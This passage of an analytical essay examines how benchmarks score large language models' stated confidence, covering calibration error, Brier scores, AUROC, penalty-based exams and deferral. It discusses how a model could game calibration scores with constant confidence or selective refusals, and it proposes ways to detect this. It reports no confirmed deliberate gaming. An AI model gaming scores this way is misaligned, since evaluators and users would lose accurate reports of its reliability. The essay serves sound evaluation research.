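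| Model | Hard exam: accuracy | Average confidence | Calibration error | Error with random confidence | GSM8K: accuracy | Average confidence | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 20.3% | 55% | 34% | 36% | 96.7% | 84% | 24% |
| o4-mini | 18.1% | 77% | 57% | 39% | 96.9% | 99% | 3% |
| o3-mini | 13.4% | 96% | 80% | 42% | 96.2% | 100% | 4% |
| o1 | 8.0% | 93% | 83% | 45% | 96.4% | 100% | 4% |

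On the hard exam, o3 had the lowest error of the four but did little better than random numbers. Its confidence was spread almost evenly over the scale, and Han and colleagues saw no strong relationship between confidence and accuracy. They point out that most models have low accuracy on this exam, so stating lower confidence is enough to reduce the error. On GSM8K, the ranking reversed. The model o1 stated 100% confidence for nearly every answer and had an error of 4%, because nearly every answer was correct.

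All four models were at least somewhat less confident on the harder test, so their confidence carried some information. The prompt also affected o3's error on GSM8K, which fell from 24% to 9% when Han and colleagues asked for an explanation of the confidence value, although o3 didn't provide one.

The published errors on the hard exam seem slightly too low. For example, o1's average confidence exceeds its accuracy by 85 percentage points, so its error over all answers must be at least that large. The random baselines are also 4 to 6 points below what evenly spread numbers should produce. A program that left out a bin of very confident answers would cause both discrepancies. If the leaderboard has the same fault, the true errors are higher, which strengthens the comparison with a constant.

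Newer models will probably look better calibrated on this kind of test because they are more accurate, even if they state confidence in the same way. Claude Fable 5.2 answers 80.2% of questions correctly on HLE-Diamond, a 1,000-question subset of the exam. A model with that accuracy would have a calibration error of about 15% if it always stated 95% confidence.

### Benchmarks that report the Brier score

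On a benchmark that ranks models by Brier score, a model can rank higher by stating different confidence for different answers. Turtel and colleagues scored forecasts of news events this way, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues did the same for their 200 private questions. Readers also need a suitable baseline to interpret the scores. ConfidenceBench uses 0.1875, the expected score of someone who guesses among four options and always states 25%. Five of the 15 models did worse.

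This baseline is too easy for accurate models to beat. A model with Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy of 82.7% could score about 0.158 by always stating 95% confidence. The table instead uses a constant confidence equal to each participant's accuracy as the baseline.

| Participant | Accuracy | Brier score | Constant's Brier score | Brier skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.50 |
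| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.28 |

The two Brier scores are almost equal, but the volunteer's confidence values improved more on the constant, while Gemini's score owes more to its higher accuracy. The human result comes from one person who had internet access and a minute per question, so the comparison is weak evidence about people in general.

The histograms help explain why some models do badly. Claude Opus 4.6, which also had a Brier score of 0.103, used the whole scale, and its accuracy rose steadily with its confidence. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which had the worst Brier score at 0.367, stated confidence of either about 25% or between 80% and 100%.

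A model can still game a proper score by refusing questions, depending on how the benchmark scores refusals. ConfidenceBench replaces a refusal with a random answer at 25% confidence, which has an expected Brier score of 0.1875 (lower is better). If a model answers with a probability $p$ of being correct and reports that probability honestly, its expected score is $p(1-p)$, which is worse than 0.1875 whenever $p$ is between 0.25 and 0.75. Refusing those questions would therefore improve the model's expected Brier score but lower its expected accuracy. There is no evidence that models did this deliberately. Most refusals came from OpenAI models and the Gemini 2.5 family on questions about the wording of books, and the majority cited copyright.

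*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on Humanity's Last Exam and found much worse results, with Brier scores from 0.332 for GPT-5-nano to 0.791 for Gemma-3n-E4B. A model that always stated 50% confidence would have scored better, at 0.25, whatever its accuracy.

### Competing proposals for a better test

Foster and Hart conclude that evaluators should test expertise with the Brier score rather than calibration alone. Their strongest argument is the result described earlier that a forecaster with feedback can pass a calibration test without knowing anything about the events. They still consider calibration useful because people can take a calibrated forecast at face value.

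Cacioli would first check whether the confidence values vary enough to be worth scoring. This screen needs only the stated values and the grades. In a previous study that Cacioli cites, models that failed the screen had an average AUROC of 0.357, compared with 0.624 for those that passed. The screen is sensible as a warning but too strict as a requirement for publication, since it would also reject some informative models, such as model A.

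Many papers from 2026 take a third approach and report ECE, the Brier score and AUROC side by side. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) shows why this helps. It compared ways of estimating confidence on 347,496 responses from six open reasoning models. One method had the best AUROC (0.672) and another had the best ECE (0.148), so reporting only one of these measures could have made either method look best.

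To tune each method, they combined the two measures into one number:

$$0.6 \times \text{AUROC} + 0.4 \times (1-\text{ECE})$$

A constant confidence equal to accuracy would get $0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 1 = 0.70$, while a hypothetical method combining the best AUROC and the best ECE would get only 0.74. Khanmohammadi and colleagues avoided selecting a constant by also requiring each method, at its best cut-off, to classify at least half the correct answers and half the wrong ones correctly. A constant fails this test because it puts all answers on the same side of any cut-off.

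Even all three scores together don't show why a model is confident. Its confidence might reflect gaps in its own knowledge, or only how hard a question looks. Wang and colleagues separate the two in their study of persistent calibration by comparing versions of a model from different stages of training. They select questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. Confidence based only on the question would be the same for both versions, so it couldn't show which one was right.

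For the open model Marin 8B on Jeopardy questions, confidence based on agreement among likely answers had an AUROC of 0.886 over the full set, and a method trained on the versions under test had an AUROC of 0.890. On the selected questions, the scores were 0.760 and 0.825, so the gap widened from 0.004 to 0.065. These models weren't trained to state confidence, so the result doesn't measure ordinary stated confidence, but evaluators could use the same design to measure it.

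### Exams with announced penalties

Another proposal is to score what the model does instead of the confidence it states. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that accuracy tests reward guessing because a wrong answer scores no worse than "I don't know". A test can change this by announcing a penalty for wrong answers and giving zero points for "I don't know".

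Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses $\lambda$ points. An answer with probability $p$ of being correct then has an expected value of $p - \lambda(1-p)$, so it is worth giving only if

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

A model should answer when it is more than 50% sure if the penalty is 1 point, and when it is more than 80% sure if the penalty is 4 points. The table shows the expected points for models A, B and C if they apply this rule to their stated confidence.

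| Penalty | Confidence needed | Model A (0.9 and 0.3) | Model B (always 0.6) | Model C (0.99 and 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 50% | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 4 | 80% | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| 19 | 95% | 0 | 0 | −50 |

Model B can only answer everything or nothing, so it scores lower than model A at the two middle penalties. Model C sorts the questions correctly but answers too often when the penalty is 1 or 19. Using several penalties is better than using one, because a penalty of 4 alone doesn't reveal model C's overconfidence. Tan and colleagues' result on rewards also supports using several, since averaging over exams with different penalties gives a proper score.

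The same group's earlier preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), objects to using calibration error as a measure of hallucination. A model can have no calibration error even if all its answers are wrong, while one that always gave correct answers with 0% confidence would have the maximum error. In many applications, users would be better off if the model withheld its answer instead of stating a low confidence that they might ignore.

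Defenders of stated confidence can reply that a number lets users with different needs decide whether an answer is reliable enough. Someone looking for ideas may want an answer with a 30% chance of being right, while someone checking a drug dose doesn't. If a model declines at a fixed threshold, neither user can make that choice. An exam score also combines a model's ability to recognize its limits with its tendency to decline, and a model may recognize its limits but answer anyway.

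### Does use expose gaming?

If a model always states the same confidence, users can't use it to decide which answers to check, and they might notice this even if the calibration score hides the problem. Suppose a system lets a model answer when its confidence reaches a cut-off and otherwise defers to a person. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, proves that a strictly increasing relabelling of the confidence values doesn't change which trade-offs between errors and deferrals are possible.

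This is because such a relabelling keeps the answers in the same order of confidence. When relabelling turns model C's reports into model A's, a user with a cut-off of 0.8 keeps the same easy answers as before. Relabelling makes it easier to choose the right cut-off, but it doesn't create a better group of answers to keep.

Shen tested 11 open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on two sets of multiple-choice questions. The smallest Qwen2.5 model had an ECE of 0.497 on science questions. Platt scaling cut this to 0.022, but AUROC was only 0.522, so the rescaled confidence was almost useless for choosing which answers to defer.

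Another common correction, isotonic regression, fits a step function that never decreases, so it can give different values the same label. It reduced the number of distinct values from an average of 20.2 to 5.3, and in the worst cases to one. A developer who uses this standard tool correctly can therefore end up with the same label for every value.

Shen also tried to guarantee a maximum error rate for the answers a system keeps. The procedure grades the answers to 200 questions and calculates an upper limit on the error rate above each possible confidence cut-off, with an adjustment for trying several cut-offs. Only three of the 22 combinations of model and question set passed when the maximum error rate was 20%, and none passed when it was 10%.

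| Model and questions | Overall error rate | Share of questions answered | Error rate on those answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, science | 8.2% | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, science | 12.1% | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, misconceptions | 21.5% | 43.6% | 14.2% |

In the first two rows, the models passed mainly because they were accurate, and an equally accurate model that stated the same confidence for every answer could have passed too. Stated confidence contributed much to the result only in the third row. Practical use therefore reveals constant confidence when a system needs to separate safe answers from risky ones, but not when the model is accurate enough to answer everything.

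Models don't seem to use their stated confidence much. In the RiskEval test, Wang and colleagues told models they would face penalties of up to 100 points for wrong answers on Humanity's Last Exam and two easier benchmarks. With a penalty of 10, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% sure. Yet the models kept answering almost every question, and their stated confidence hardly changed. Explicitly telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made no real difference.

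The researchers then decided for the models by applying the penalty rule to their stated confidence. On the hard exam, with points scaled by the size of the penalty, GPT-5-nano's average result improved from −0.688 to −0.004 and Gemini 3 Flash's from −0.517 to −0.169. The researchers take such gains as a sign that models have useful information about their uncertainty but don't act on it.

The experiment clearly shows that the models answered too often under high penalties, but the gains don't show that the models' confidence picked out the right answers to withhold. A model that declined every question would have scored zero, which is better than all ten models did even with the rule. The rule would have declined every question for a model that always stated 50% confidence. GPT-5-nano's average confidence was 0.51, so most of its gain probably came from declining nearly everything. Models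 may also decide whether to answer using an internal signal that differs from the confidence they state.

### Accidental and deliberate gaming

A model can game calibration scores by stating a constant confidence. This is mathematically certain, and Chidambaram and Ge demonstrated it on a real classifier. Faults in a benchmark can make gaming easier still. Shen found that the version of TruthfulQA used in the study, a test of common misconceptions, listed the correct option first in all 817 questions. A model that always chose the first option with 100% confidence would have had perfect accuracy, ECE and Brier scores. Shen shuffled the options before testing.

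There is also good evidence that ordinary training and testing can produce results that look gamed. In Shen's tests, the median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for models of every size. Larger models had lower ECE mainly because their accuracy rose towards that level. The same thing happened with o1 on GSM8K. Training on calibration rewards can also lower ECE mostly by moving average confidence towards accuracy, as the HotpotQA results for RLCR showed.

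On hard questions, though, models' habit of stating high confidence usually produces very poor scores. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) audited models from six laboratories, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and found that 120 of 167 wrong answers had a stated confidence above 80, while only 15 were below 50. These numbers show that recent models still state high confidence in wrong answers, but they don't measure discrimination, since correct answers might have had even higher confidence.

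Some models are underconfident. *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb* (Kirgis, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 stated 25% confidence on a web-search benchmark where it was right 75% of the time. Kirgis suspects that OpenAI's training overcorrected for the overconfidence of earlier models. Such underconfidence would produce a poor calibration score, not a gamed one.

None of these studies documents a model or a laboratory deliberately gaming a calibration score. Damani and colleagues' experiment with impossible answers comes closest, but the prompt had suggested the trick and the model learned it from the reward, so the experiment doesn't show that the model understood or intended the effect on its score.

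Two findings make widespread deliberate gaming less likely. First, laboratories could cut their calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam to a few per cent with a one-line instruction to state the expected accuracy, yet the published errors for leading models are mostly between 38% and 57%. Second, models in RiskEval barely reacted to large announced penalties. Neither finding rules out such gaming, because laboratories may not care about their calibration error on the exam, and RiskEval didn't reward models for the confidence they stated.

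Researchers could easily test directly whether a model adapts its stated confidence to the score. They would ask it the same questions twice, telling it in one run that ECE will determine its score and in the other that the Brier score will. A model that reports its real estimates should state about the same values both times. If its answers move towards a constant only when it is told ECE will be used, it would be adapting to the score. Researchers should repeat the test with reworded announcements, because stated confidence also changes for unrelated reasons.

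### What to report

An evaluator who has a confidence value and a grade for each answer can make most of these problems visible without asking the model anything more:

1. Publish a histogram of the stated values, with the number of answers and the accuracy at each common value. This reveals a constant, a cluster near 95%, or a split like Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's.
2. Score a constant equal to overall accuracy on the same answers. If the test has distinct parts, such as easy and hard sections, add a baseline that uses the accuracy of each part.
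3. Report the Brier score with its calibration and refinement parts, and explain the grouping and any correction for small groups. A reader can then see whether the model needs better labels or better information.
4. Report AUROC and the share of tied pairs. It also helps to state how many errors a user would find by checking the least confident fifth of the answers.
5. Count refusals, unreadable values and excluded responses, and show the scores under at least two rules for handling them.

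The last item can matter even when the missing responses seem to be random failures. In Cacioli's study of small models, 18.8% of correct answers and 10.1% of wrong ones had no readable result. Khanmohammadi and colleagues excluded about 6.5% of outputs, mostly because they were empty or repetitive, which left between 44,409 and 50,792 test responses per model.

Evaluators should also release the stated confidence and grade for each answer, which they can do without revealing private questions. Others could then calculate the missing scores and, for Humanity's Last Exam, determine whether GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 score better than they would by stating the same confidence for every answer.
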